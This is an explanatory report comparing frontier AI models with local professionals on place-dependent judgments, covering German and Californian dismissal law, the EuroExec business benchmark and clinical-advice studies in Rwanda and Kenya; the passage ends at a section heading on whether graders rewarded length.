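# Do general-purpose AI models lose to local experts on context-dependent judgments?

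## What makes a judgment local, and what it means to lose to an expert

A general-purpose AI model is a language model trained for all kinds of tasks rather than for one profession or country. The most capable of these at a given time are called frontier models. People in many countries ask the same models the same questions, and many of those questions concern law, medicine or business, where the right answer often depends on the place. A context-dependent judgment is a decision that changes with local rules, resources or customs. Local experts are professionals who practise in the place a question concerns, and researchers in several fields have compared models with them on such judgments.

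Models do better than local professionals in some studies and worse in others, but the studies differ in their questions, their definitions of an expert and their grading methods. It helps to see what a local mistake looks like before interpreting the results.

### One question in two countries

For example, an employer might ask what it takes to dismiss an employee. The firm has 40 employees. The employee is 30, joined at 20 and works in the warehouse, where falling orders have left too little to do.

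If the firm is in Germany, the employer needs a legally accepted reason to dismiss someone. *Termination of Employment*, a guide from Germany Trade & Invest, the federal agency that advises foreign investors, says this rule covers companies with more than ten staff, once the job has lasted more than six months. The reason must relate to the employee personally (a long illness with a poor outlook, for instance), to the employee's conduct or to the needs of the business, such as a shortage of orders. Even then, the employer must first consider milder steps, such as another post in the firm, and apply social criteria in choosing whom to dismiss.

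If a workplace has a works council, which employees elect to represent them, the employer must consult it before every dismissal and give it the reasons, according to section 102 of Germany's Works Constitution Act (in the English translation hosted by juris). A notice given without this consultation is void. The council has a week to object in writing, and silence counts as consent. The employer can still give notice after an objection. But if the objection rests on one of the grounds in the Act and the employee sues, the employer must generally keep the employee on, at the employee's request, until the court's final decision. The notice must be on paper, not sent by email. The notice period rises with length of service from four weeks to seven months, and Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions, lists four months for ten years' service.

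Most of this would not apply if the firm were in California. Under Justia's *CA Labor Code § 2922* (2024), a job with no fixed term can end "at the will of either party on notice to the other", with no minimum notice period. The US government's *Termination guidance for employers* (2025) explains that every state except Montana allows this arrangement, called employment at will, and that the employer may dismiss a worker at any time and for any reason that is not illegal. Illegal reasons include discrimination and retaliation against someone who reported unsafe work. The rule may not apply to employees with a signed contract, a union agreement or a public-sector job. Federal wage law requires neither advance notice nor severance pay, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Wages, Pay and Benefits*, but the separate WARN Act requires notice before some lay-offs, and individual states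 may have their own rules.

"Tell the employee today, and make sure the motive is not discriminatory" is roughly sound advice in California, but a dismissal that follows it in Germany is void. The American rule is unusual internationally. NCSL, the association of US state legislatures, counts the United States among a handful of countries where employment at will predominates.

### Four ways a fluent answer can be wrong

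A model can give the German employer a bad answer for quite different reasons, and the text of the answer often won't show which reason applies.

**The fact is missing.** Germany's statutory notice periods apply only where no collective agreement replaces them. Eurofound reports that the agreed periods run from one week, for some newly hired building workers, to six months before the end of a quarter in the public service. Giving the right period therefore requires knowing the agreement for that trade and region. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains why rare facts like these are hard for a language model to retain. Training adjusts the model a little each time it predicts the next piece of text, so a rare fact produces few adjustments, and later text can overwrite them. A common phrase is also the safer prediction when the true continuation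 is rare. "Two weeks' notice" is a stock phrase in English, and a model with no firm record of the German rule might well produce it, although in Germany two weeks is the period for an employee on probation.

**The model assumes the wrong country.** A model may be able to state the German rules correctly when the question mentions Germany, but still give the American ones when it doesn't. A jurisdiction is any territory with its own binding rules, and a model's default jurisdiction is the country whose rules it assumes when the question names none. The language of the question is only a partial clue. An employer who writes in German may be in Austria or Switzerland, and one who writes in English could be almost anywhere. Even "the United States" is sometimes too broad. Under section 39-2-904 of the Montana Code Annotated (2023), an employer needs good cause to dismiss an employee after the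 probationary period, so the standard American answer is wrong in Montana.

**The rule is out of date.** German law once excluded service before the age of 25 when calculating notice periods. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Seda Kücükdeveci v Swedex GmbH & Co. KG* (2010), held that this was age discrimination, and the German parliament repealed the rule with effect from 1 January 2019. The warehouse worker is now entitled to four months' notice because all ten years of service count, rather than the two months due under the old rule, which counted only five. WIPO's *German Civil Code BGB*, an English translation on the website of the UN agency for intellectual property, includes amendments only up to October 2013 and so still contains the old rule. A model can therefore be wrong about a recent change because its training data ended too early, or because the data contained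 the old rule many times and the new one only a few times.

**Practice differs from the written law.** The same sentence about age 25 stayed in the code for almost nine years after the European judgment. During that time, a model that quoted the code word for word would have misled the employer. A paper for a 2011 hearing in the German parliament said that no judge would apply the sentence any more and that employers had probably heard this.

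Severance pay is a more lasting example. Handelsverband Bayern's *Abfindung bei Kündigung*, a leaflet from the Bavarian retailers' association, explains that German law gives dismissed employees no general right to severance, but lawsuits over dismissal often end in a payment because a valid dismissal is so hard to achieve. In ArbG Augsburg's *Beschluss v. 07.01.2025* (2025), an order from the Augsburg labour court, the parties followed the court's urgent advice to settle. The job ended on the date in the notice, and the employer paid 8,000 euros. A German employment lawyer writing in Mondaq's *Comparative Guides* even says that almost every dismissed employee sues. This is a practitioner's impression, not a count, but clients pay lawyers for such impressions. "You owe no severance" is correct as a statement of the law, but an employer who budgets on it may still end up paying.

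### Four kinds of regional question

Whether a model risks these errors depends on what the question asks for. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a test built from exam questions from 86 countries, distinguishes four kinds of question. The medical and legal examples below are not from the paper.

| Kind of question | How the answer relates to the place | Example |
|---|---|---|
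| Region-agnostic | The answer is the same everywhere | How does penicillin kill bacteria? |
| Region-conditional | The answer varies by country | May a pharmacist sell this antibiotic without a prescription? |
| Region-anchored | The answer is a widely documented fact about one place | In which year did Germany's Basic Law come into force? |
| Region-embedded | The answer is a fact about one place, recorded mainly in local sources | Which symptom do patients in this district mean by a certain dialect word? |

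Region-anchored and region-embedded questions differ by degree. Romanou and colleagues separate them by whether major English-language reference works reliably document the fact or a reader would normally need native-language or specialist regional sources to find it.

The dismissal question is region-conditional, but answering it for a real firm takes more than one kind of knowledge. Counting four months forward from a date is the same everywhere, while the collective agreement for one trade in one region may be recorded only in German. A model could do well on everything except the agreement and still give the wrong date.

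Exam questions also have fixed answers, while many professional judgments depend on circumstances that no exam board writes down. Sending a patient with a severe headache for a brain scan may be good advice in a capital city but useless a day's journey from the nearest scanner. The same national guideline applies in both places, so naming the country in the question would not be enough to get a workable answer for the remote patient.

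### Three meanings of "losing"

"The model loses to the expert" sounds like a single claim. It can mean at least three things, and they come apart quite easily.

Losing to an expert may mean that the model's answer falls below a professional standard, so that a lawyer who gave it would be negligent or a candidate would fail the licensing examination. This test doesn't require comparing the model with a person, and the standard doesn't depend on how good the available advisers are.

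Losing to an expert may mean giving a worse answer than a specialist with time to prepare. In the warehouse case, that specialist would be an employment lawyer with, say, fifteen years in the German labour courts, who has the personnel file, the collective agreement and a free afternoon. This is a demanding comparison and a slightly artificial one, since few small employers ever pay for an afternoon of such a lawyer's time.

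Losing to an expert may also mean giving a worse answer than the user would have got from the person available to them. For the owner of a small firm, that could be the bookkeeper. For a patient, it could be a nurse with a long queue, or nobody.

A model can lose in the first two senses and win in the third. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the professional standard requires 90 correct answers to a hundred questions like the one about the warehouse worker. The prepared specialist gets 96 right, the model 80 and the bookkeeper 55. The standard and the specialist are the same for every user, but the person within reach, here the bookkeeper, varies with money, distance and the hour of the day. A large company with its own German employment lawyers could be worse off using the same model instead of asking them.

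The owner may still be better off asking the bookkeeper. Suppose that in 40 of the 45 cases the bookkeeper cannot answer, the bookkeeper admits it and recommends a lawyer. Only five wrong answers then reach the owner. Badhe and colleagues note that on rare topics, language models frequently produce fluent false statements when they should express uncertainty, so the model's 20 errors might all look like advice. Whether the model wins in the third sense depends on how a study counts "I don't know" and on what the user does next.

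The word "expert" must also be defined carefully. A partner in a law firm and a clinician in the first year after training are both local professionals, and a model that beats one may not beat the other. A comparison means little unless the reader knows the training and experience of the people the model was compared with.

### How graders compare the answers

Most comparisons of this type start from a vignette, a short written case like the paragraph about the firm with 40 staff. The model and the expert each write an answer to the same vignette. This is fair in that both get the same facts, but unrealistic because in a real consultation the adviser would have to think to ask for the employee's age, the length of service and the shortage of orders. Knowing what to ask (is there a works council?) is a large part of local expertise.

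Graders then need criteria. A rubric is a fixed set of qualities on which they score every answer, usually from 1 to 5. The same rubric fits any question, so a researcher can average scores over hundreds of them. But averaging across the qualities can hide the error at issue here. Suppose the rubric covers accuracy, clarity, structure and tone, and the German employer receives the Californian answer in excellent prose. If a grader gives it 1 for accuracy and 5 for everything else, advice that makes the dismissal void scores an average of 4 out of 5.

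A checklist, by contrast, lists the points that a good answer to one particular question should contain. For the warehouse worker, it might include consulting the works council, waiting up to a week for its reply, looking for another post in the firm, putting the notice in writing and allowing a four-month notice period. The Californian answer would score zero. But writing a checklist takes local knowledge, and answers get credit only for points its author thought of. If the author left out the likelihood of a lawsuit and a settlement, an expert who warns the employer about it gets no credit for what may be the most useful part of the answer. Weighting all points equally is also a problem, because failing to consult the works council invalidates the dismissal, while some other omissions do not.

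Blind grading means that the grader is not told whether a person or a model wrote the answer. This guards against prejudice in either direction, although an experienced grader may guess from the style, and a grader who prefers long, orderly answers can favour one side without guessing. Blinding also does not make up for gaps in the grader's knowledge. Someone who has only practised in California could read the Californian answer blind, find nothing wrong with it and give it 5 for accuracy too.

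## EuroExec: European business decisions graded by professionals

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, August 2026) tested six frontier models on 413 business problems set in Europe, with professionals grading every answer by hand. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9% of them. On a sample of 33 problems, answers written by experts passed 92.4% of the time. *EuroExec* concludes that frontier models fall well below the professional standard for work people already use them to do.

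The authors work for Sovrano AI. According to its recruiting page, *Get paid to make AI smarter*, the company works with leading developers of frontier models and pays specialists to compare those models' answers, train the models and probe them for faults. It therefore sells expert human judgment. Both of the paper's main conclusions suit this business: experts beat the models, and human graders do a better job than automatic ones, including an LLM judge. This is a good reason to look closely at the design, which the paper describes in enough detail to examine.

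### From a real case to a graded answer

Arnal and colleagues selected 47 experts by screening CVs and interviewing candidates individually. All had a background in European business or management and first-hand experience in the field they wrote about. Ten of them wrote 74 tasks in finance, 11 wrote 85 in marketing, 14 wrote 113 in business and 12 wrote 141 in product. The paper doesn't report their years of experience, but they worked part-time and remotely for a monthly stipend in line with early-career professional pay in their countries, so "executive" in the title is a safer description of the tasks than of the experts.

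Each expert turned cases from their own working life into questions of about 200 words. Each question had to name a specific place, include at least one point of friction and state a goal without hinting at the steps. It also had to contain all the information needed for an answer and be specific to a European market. The paper's example is a works-council step in a German personnel decision, as in the warehouse case. The expert also wrote a checklist of five to ten points for each question.

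Two automatic filters followed. In the first, a language model checked for faults such as a question that gives away its own checklist. The second, called the Difficulty Gate, made sure the tasks were hard. Claude Haiku 4.5, which is smaller and weaker than the two Claude models in the main test, answered the question, and another model counted the checklist points its answer covered. If Haiku covered more than 60% of the points on average over five runs, the expert had to rewrite the question, the checklist or both. Getting a task through took about 30 attempts on average.

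The six frontier models then received each question as a single prompt, with no web search, files, other tools or earlier conversation. Two experts from the relevant field graded each answer blind, using three methods:

- They scored it on a rubric of five qualities: domain knowledge, reasoning, communication, actionability (are the steps concrete and realistic?) and localization, meaning how well the answer follows the customs, rules and institutions of the market.
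- They marked each checklist point as hit, partly hit or missed.
- They ranked all the answers to the question from best to worst.

Grading the six answers to one question took about five hours. With two graders and 413 questions, that comes to more than 4,000 hours.

The paper's main measure, the Solve Rate, is the share of tasks that a model solves. A model solves a task if its answer has a mean rubric score of at least 3 out of 5 and covers at least 60% of the checklist, with half a point for a partial hit. On an eight-point checklist, that means at least five points. The authors call this a generous pass mark.

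### Experts and models on the same 33 tasks

The two headline figures, 56.9% and 92.4%, come from different sets of tasks. The experts wrote answers to only 33 of the 413 tasks, and all six models did worse on those 33 than on the full set, with Claude Fable 5 falling to 39.4%. Only the results on those 33 tasks allow a fair comparison between the experts and the models. Arnal and colleagues do not explain how they chose these tasks or why they were harder for the models.

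| Who answered | Solve Rate, all 413 tasks (%) | Solve Rate, 33 tasks (%) | Mean rubric score, 33 tasks | Checklist covered, 33 tasks (%) | Ranked first, 33 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | not tested | 92.4 | 4.33 | 94.9 | 74.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9 | 39.4 | 4.04 | 54.8 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3 | 33.3 | 3.80 | 51.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1 | 21.2 | 3.62 | 46.6 | 3.0 |
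| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9 | 24.2 | 3.50 | 45.3 | 4.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1 | 12.1 | 3.16 | 37.8 | 1.5 |
| Mistral Large | 18.4 | 13.6 | 3.05 | 36.9 | 1.5 |

Two people graded each answer, so the experts' answers and Fable 5's each received 66 gradings across the 33 tasks. The percentages correspond to 61 passes for the experts and 26 for Fable 5. With so few tasks, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is roughly 17 percentage points either way, but chance is still not a plausible explanation for a 53-point gap.

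The experts' lead over Fable 5 is small on the rubric and large on the checklist. The experts averaged 4.33 on the rubric and Fable 5 averaged 4.04. On the checklist, the experts covered 94.9% of the points and Fable 5 covered 54.8%. Since Fable 5's average rubric score is well above the required 3, most of its failures must come from the checklist. How well the Solve Rate measures professional judgment therefore depends on what the experts put on those lists.

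### A German grocery chain considers Italy

The paper reproduces one task in full, with a model's answer and both sets of grades. In the task, the user is the chief executive of a German grocery chain with 2,000 stores in Germany, Austria and the Czech Republic. The board wants 20% more revenue within five years and a higher EBITDA margin. EBITDA is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, a common measure of operating profit. The company's debt is 3.5 times its EBITDA and may not exceed 4 times EBITDA.

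| | Now | Target in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €12 billion | €14.4 billion |
| EBITDA margin | 6% | 7% |
| EBITDA | €720 million | €1,008 million |
| Debt | €2.52 billion | not stated |
| Highest debt allowed | €2.88 billion | €4.03 billion |

The company can therefore borrow another €360 million today. The chief executive has three options and wants a one-page memo that recommends one of them:

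- Open 300 stores in northern Italy at €4 million each and build a distribution network for €250 million, €1.45 billion in all.
- Form a joint venture with an Italian supermarket chain that has 150 stores and €2.1 billion in revenue, and convert 100 of its stores for €1 million each.
- Spend 80% of the investment budget on automation, online ordering and better store formats in Germany, and try out 40 leased stores in Italy.

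The model recommended the German option with the Italian trial. It correctly calculated that borrowing €1.45 billion at once would exceed the room for new debt by about €1.1 billion and push debt to roughly 5.5 times EBITDA. It therefore called the 300 stores "financially unviable". That verdict is too quick, because the company would spend the money over several years. If EBITDA reached the board's target by the end of that period, the same total debt of €3.97 billion would be 3.9 times EBITDA, just inside the limit. The plan would be risky, but the starting figures alone don't rule it out.

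The growth plan is the weakest part of the memo. The board wants €2.4 billion of extra revenue. The model estimated that existing stores would supply €1.5–1.9 billion of this by growing 2–3% a year, but 2% a year for five years adds only about €1.25 billion. Forty Italian stores with the chain's average sales of €6 million would add another €240 million. That leaves a gap of €250–900 million, which the memo attributes to new stores in the existing countries without giving any figures. The profit target depends on the same missing revenue. Raising the margin by one point on today's sales brings in €120 million of the €288 million required, and the other €168 million is the profit on the extra revenue.

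The expert's checklist had eight points. In short, a good answer should:

1. make a clear recommendation and give a reason or two for rejecting the other options;
2. quantify what Italy would contribute to revenue and EBITDA over five years;
3. weigh economic against social factors, especially the reputational and political risk of job cuts;
4. name the top three to five risks, with a remedy for each;
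5. state investment and EBITDA at the end of year five;
6. break the investment down into its main parts;
7. compare labour costs with and without entry into Italy;
8. compare the chosen option with not entering Italy, on revenue, margin, investment, labour costs and EBITDA.

The memo plainly meets the first point. It names one main risk, the shortfall in revenue, and never mentions job cuts. It also gives no total or breakdown for investment in the recommended option.

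| | Domain | Localization | Reasoning | Communication | Actionability | Mean | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.2 | 2 of 8 |
| The other grader | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 of 8 |

Both graders failed the answer and thought poorly of its reasoning. Their checklist scores were half a point apart, but one grader gave it 4 for localization and the other gave it 1. The paper doesn't include reasons for the scores. The memo has little about Italian or German institutions, so perhaps the grader who gave it 4 saw nothing wrong for the market, while the one who gave it 1 saw nothing specific to that market.

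Little in the checklist is local either. Points 1, 2, 5, 6 and 8 would suit a Canadian chain considering Mexico. The comparison of labour costs needs a figure for northern Italy, but the question supplies it (20% more than in the chain's current markets). The points on job cuts and risks come closest to local knowledge, since unions and politicians react differently in different countries, but an answer could earn full credit for them without naming any German or Italian rule. The checklist has no point on consulting works councils, though an adviser who knew German employment law might have warned that the chain would have to do so, in any store that has one, if automation led to dismissals.

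### Hard questions, and experts who wrote the checklists

The Difficulty Gate removed tasks that a language model found easy, but nobody rewrote a task because an expert had found it easy. This difference affects the scores. Suppose an expert's first checklist has ten points and Haiku covers eight of them. The expert can make the decision harder, for example by adding a constraint that rules out the obvious option, or leave the decision alone and replace a few of the eight points with others that a model is unlikely to mention. Either change gets the task through the gate, but only the first makes it a better test of judgment.

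For example, the gate rejected a task in which a US software company had to choose one European country for its launch while its board, finance chief and sales team each favoured a different one. The checklist included recommending exactly one country and staying within the budget, and Haiku covered 96% of the points on average.

Arnal and colleagues defend the gate as a way to make sure that every question challenges current frontier models. They add, correctly, that using automatic grading there does not make the later human grading less reliable, but the selection effect remains. They also report that even the strongest models solve only a little over half of the easiest tasks. Those tasks also passed the gate, however, so they are easy only compared with the rest. The 56.9% is a score on questions that experts had reworked until a related model did badly, and Fable 5 might do much better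 on the questions that executives ordinarily ask.

Authorship might explain why the experts did so well on the same tasks, though selection cannot. The people who wrote the 33 expert answers had also written the questions and checklists, and they knew the real cases behind them. In the grocery task, the chief executive wants a one-page memo on three options, all of which involve Italy. Someone who has already listed "compare with not entering Italy" as essential will make room for that comparison, but another competent consultant might leave it out and lose the points.

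The study lacks a comparison with a second expert in the same field who, like the model, sees only the question. That comparison would show how much of the 92.4% comes from professional skill and how much from knowing the checklist. EuroExec acknowledges that having expert answers to only 33 tasks makes some results harder to interpret, but it does not discuss the advantage the experts had from writing the questions. Without such a test, 92.4% is better read as a ceiling than as a typical professional's score. The study also has no equivalent of the small firm's bookkeeper, so it cannot show whether a manager without access to a specialist would be better off with the model.

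The rankings are harder to dismiss. In 49 of the 66 gradings, the grader ranked the expert's answer above those of all six models, so Fable 5 can have outranked the expert in at most 17, or about a quarter. It came first in six. Graders could see the checklist, so their rankings were not fully independent of it, but each grader's ranking followed their own rubric scores more closely than the checklist results. Length doesn't seem to have mattered much, since the models' longer answers scored barely higher on either the rubric or the checklist.

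Blinding may have been imperfect. *GDPval* (2025), which also has professionals compare models' work with that of human experts, warns that graders may have recognised models by their style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. EuroExec's graders read hundreds of model answers, and some may have recognised a colleague's writing. Even so, a preference this strong is decent evidence that the experts' answers were better than anything the models produced in one attempt without tools, though the size of the gap is less certain.

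### How far the graders agreed

Graders often disagreed across the study, as they did when they gave a 4 and a 1 for localization. The correlation between two graders' rubric scores for the same answer was only 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For the checklist it was 0.52. For the rankings, Arnal and colleagues used Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of answer pairs that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. It was 0.34, so two graders agreed on which of two answers was better about two times in three, compared with one time in two by chance.

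EuroExec argues that people are bound to differ where no single answer is right, and that the differences even out over hundreds of tasks. The evidence for the second claim is good. The gap between each model and the next in the overall ranking is far too large to be chance, and by the paper's calculation, 150 tasks would have been enough to establish the order. Solve Rates from the ten harshest graders alone and from the ten most lenient alone gave nearly the same order of models, although the harsh graders' results could not clearly separate Fable 5 from GPT-5.5. On the checklist, the least common combination of verdicts was one grader marking a point as hit and the other marking it as missed.

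So the ranking of the models is trustworthy, but a single grade for a single answer is not very reliable. Averaging also doesn't correct for tastes that the graders share. One company selected all 47 experts, and the same group wrote the questions, the checklists and the expert answers and then did the grading. If this group likes memos packed with figures more than other European managers do, every model that writes a different kind of memo will lose points.

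The low agreement also affects how to interpret the experts' score. Two professionals using the same checklist often disagreed on how fully an answer met it. If each had written their own checklist, the two lists would probably have differed much more, and an expert answering a colleague's question would have missed some of the colleague's points.

### Is the difficulty European?

If models do worse than European experts, it could be mainly because they are bad at long, open-ended business problems anywhere. Arnal and colleagues report results that lean towards this explanation. Localization and communication were among the models' stronger qualities, and reasoning was the weakest for all of them. If the main problem were unfamiliarity with European markets, localization would probably be the weakest.

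The localization score is imprecise, however. It correlated at 0.75 with the average of the other four qualities, which suggests that graders were partly recording a general impression. The paper describes matching graders to tasks by field but mentions no matching by country. A marketing expert from Portugal might have had to judge whether an answer suited the Czech market, and could have missed a mistake because they didn't know that market.

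The questions also leave little room for some of the most common local errors. Each one names the place it concerns, so a model never has to guess the jurisdiction, and each is meant to contain the facts needed to answer it. A question from an employer who forgets to mention Germany, or one that depends on a collective agreement recorded only in German sources, would be a much harder test of local knowledge. The design of the questions may partly explain the models' good localization scores.

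The paper leaves the analysis of failures to future work, so we don't know how many of the missed checklist points depended on local knowledge. It does print five checklists, with 28 points in total: the one for the grocery chain and four from tasks that the filters rejected. On a strict count, only three of the 28 points require knowledge of European rules or customs. One says that selling software in Spain takes native Spanish speakers on the team, and another that the software must run in Amazon's Spanish data region to meet ENS, a Spanish security standard. The third concerns EU machinery law and robotic arms in a Barcelona factory. The share could well be higher in the final set, which excludes four of these five tasks. Still, experts wrote these tasks under instructions to make them specific to a European market.

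EuroExec has no control set of tasks from outside Europe that experts wrote, filtered and graded in the same way, which would show whether the European setting matters. The available substitutes are imperfect. One of them, *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), covers 615 open-ended questions from business cases, without a European focus, and compares answers with the points in instructors' solutions. With separate credit for each point, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 87.2%, though the models met all the points for a question much less often. GPT-5.5, a later version, covered only 58.4% of the checklist points in EuroExec, almost 29 points below GPT-5.4's score. This difference may not be due to Europe, because EuroExec's experts had to rewrite any task on which Haiku scored above 60%, and a rule like that could produce a large drop in any country.

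*GDPval* is more directly comparable because it also compares models with people. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to the US economy, and its experts have an average of 14 years of experience. In the 2025 results, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of cases. An update raised the top figure to roughly 74%. Fable 5's share in EuroExec is far lower, at most a quarter.

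Fable 5's result in EuroExec could reflect a general weakness on plain-text work rather than a lack of European context. EuroExec consists of written questions and written answers, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that models did far worse on GDPval tasks that called for plain text than on those that called for documents or spreadsheets. Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of the plain-text comparisons and GPT-5 won 22%, while Claude won 46% of those involving PDF files. The plain-text tasks on which these 2025 models lost heavily to experts had nothing particularly European about them.

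### Models released since the test

EuroExec's results also cover models that their makers have since replaced, and they include none of the newer models named here. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis lists Claude Opus 5 as released in July 2026, a month before the study appeared, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September, Gemini 4 Carbon in October and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. OpenAI's release page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes this successor to GPT-5.5 as a leader in professional work, among other fields.

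Arnal and colleagues expect it to become steadily harder to add new models as they lose access to the original graders. A new panel would give somewhat different grades, so the researchers would eventually have to repeat the whole study, which would take about another 4,000 hours.

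## Written clinical advice in Rwanda and Kenya

In two 2026 studies, one in Rwanda and one in Kenya, five models outscored local clinicians on almost every measure, often by a wide margin. Local health workers supplied questions about patients, the clinicians and models answered them, and local doctors scored the answers. Unlike EuroExec's experts, the clinicians had not written the questions they answered, so they and the models started from the same text.

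### Questions from Rwandan community health workers

Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers have narrow training, but their work ranges from malaria to family planning and mental health. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues asked 101 of these workers, in four districts, to record questions about typical patients. The researchers wanted open questions from the field, unlike the multiple-choice items in AfriMed-QA, an earlier African medical test. The workers described each patient, gave their own assessment and asked for advice, all in Kinyarwanda, the national language. Nurses listened to all 7,143 recordings and kept 5,609, rejecting the rest as incomplete, inaudible or otherwise unsuitable.

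Fourteen general practitioners with two to five years' experience and six senior nurses with at least five years' experience answered most of these questions. Five models answered the same questions: Gemini-2-Flash (Gemini-2 for short), GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B, which is specialised for medicine. The researchers drew a random sample for grading and dropped 18 questions on which the graders could not resolve their disagreements, leaving 506.

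Six senior doctors graded the answers, with two scoring each one from 1 to 5 on 11 measures, including accuracy, omissions, possible harm and understanding of the local context. "Senior" meant at least three years' experience, so some graders may have been no more experienced than the general practitioners they were grading. The paper's description of the grading does not mention blinding.

With questions in English, Gemini-2 averaged 4.56 out of 5, GPT-4o 4.53, o3-mini 4.49, DeepSeek R1 4.16 and Meditron 3.99. All five scored higher than the clinicians. Gemini-2 outscored the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points, and by 0.38 to 1.10 points on every measure. Its scores also varied less by topic. The general practitioners averaged 3.42 on family planning, while Gemini-2's lowest topic average was 4.32.

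Rutunda and colleagues print one question and two answers as an example. A health worker asked about a 52-year-old woman weighing 38 kilograms who had begun speaking loudly during a discussion commemorating the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi. The health worker had taken her somewhere quiet and wanted to know what else would help. The clinician replied in fewer than 80 words that the woman might have post-traumatic stress disorder, that most people with it also have other mental disorders, and that she needed a psychiatrist.

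Gemini-2's answer has more than 600 words. It suggests offering the woman water, leading her through a breathing exercise and calming her by having her name things she can see, touch and hear. It warns against asking about the genocide, supplies comforting phrases in Kinyarwanda and notes that at 38 kilograms she may be malnourished. A worker with a distressed patient could use most of this immediately.

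The answer has less local content than it seems to, though. It mentions the annual commemorations and the community courts that tried genocide suspects, but it doesn't name a place to send the woman. It lists types of facility, with advice to the worker to find out what exists nearby, and ends with a question about what resources the community has. The clinician didn't name a place either.

The graders scored 105 of the questions entirely in Kinyarwanda. Meditron's answers in that language were unusable. The other four models scored on average 0.15 points lower than in English, but still higher than the clinicians. The drop was small, but linguists had checked every transcript against the recording before the models received it. A service that gave a model unchecked speech-recognition transcripts could see a larger drop.

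A model's answer cost $0.0035 on average in English and $0.0044 in Kinyarwanda. Kinyarwanda cost more because models break it into more pieces and providers charge by the piece. A general practitioner's answer cost $5.43 and a nurse's $3.80, which Rutunda and colleagues think is above the usual rates. Checking the model's answers would reduce the savings. The graders earned $9.17 per assessment, more than a general practitioner earned for writing an answer. The researchers calculate that if every community health worker asked one question per working day, checking the answers at a tenth of the graders' rate would cost Rwanda over $13 million a year.

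### Cases from Kenyan nurses

Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, used much the same method in Kenya. The two papers share six authors and nearly identical measures, so they are not fully independent. 145 nurses from three counties wrote the vignettes, and 51 doctors answered them as if advising a nurse. The researchers drew 507 vignettes for grading from 12 areas of nursing, including child health, surgery and palliative care.

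The models were GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-R1, o3 and MedGemma, a small medical model from Google. Six family physicians, each with 10 to 16 years of practice, graded the answers blind and in pairs. The panel was more experienced than Rwanda's. Higher is better for every score in the table of means.

| Measure | Doctors | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the critical information | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
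| Accuracy and expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| Alignment with medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Logical structure | 2.96 | 4.30–4.73 |
| Understanding of the question | 2.99 | 4.32–4.74 |
| Low severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Clarity | 3.95 | 4.65–4.80 |
| Little irrelevant content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
| Regional, cultural and resource factors | 4.33 | up to 4.86 (o3) |
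| No demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91–4.94 |

A doctor's answer cost about $3.35, while an answer from GPT-4.1, Gemini or o3 cost at most one to two cents. The five models had similar scores, with o3 usually slightly ahead.

The Kenyan doctors scored 4.33 on regional, cultural and resource factors, their second-highest score, and trailed o3 by about half a point. On guideline alignment, they trailed it by almost two points. So the models' lead came mostly from general medical knowledge, explained in full, and much less from knowing Kenya better than the doctors did. A comparison on a subject that depends little on local context suggests the same. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* (2026), a model with access to reference documents averaged 4.37 out of 5 and clinicians averaged 3.58, a gap close to the one in Rwanda.

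The measure of regional factors also has limits. A grader can see that an answer considers cost or offers an alternative to an expensive drug, but can't tell from a vignette whether the clinic has the drug that week, whether the patient can pay for transport, or whether the referral hospital is accepting patients. A nurse at the clinic would know these things, and an answer could score 5 without getting any of them right.

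### The conditions the doctors worked under

The African clinicians had few of the advantages that EuroExec gave its experts. Of the 51 Kenyan doctors, 27 had less than a year's professional experience. The group wrote more than 5,300 answers by hand in a workshop, about a hundred per doctor, and typically spent 10 to 15 minutes on each one. In Rwanda, 20 clinicians wrote 5,422 answers, an average of 271 each. The project paid them per answer, so they earned nothing extra for longer ones.

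The models and the doctors also received different instructions. The Kenyan researchers told each model that it was a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya, that nurses would be asking the questions, and that it should use local guidelines and suit its advice to a community nurse's practice. The doctors received a general framework for their answers, which covered a short case summary, a likely diagnosis with up to three alternatives, treatment and tests. They had no instruction to write like professors, and they could reasonably assume that a nurse already knew the basics. Mwaniki and colleagues accept that the two tasks "were not designed to be directly equivalent". They describe the doctors' task as practical guidance to a colleague and the models' as a test of their best performance.

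The prompt also named the country, as EuroExec's questions did, so the study could not reveal a model's default jurisdiction.

The selection of answers in the Kenyan study helped the doctors. Before the analysis, the researchers removed 231 poor or incomplete handwritten answers, then 15 more that didn't fit the nurse's question. They report no similar removal of the models' answers. The doctors' low scores in the table therefore reflect only the better part of what they wrote.

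In both countries, clinicians also screened out vignettes with too little information to answer, so neither study tested whether the models or the doctors would notice a missing detail, such as the patient's age or the drugs already given.

### Did the graders reward length?

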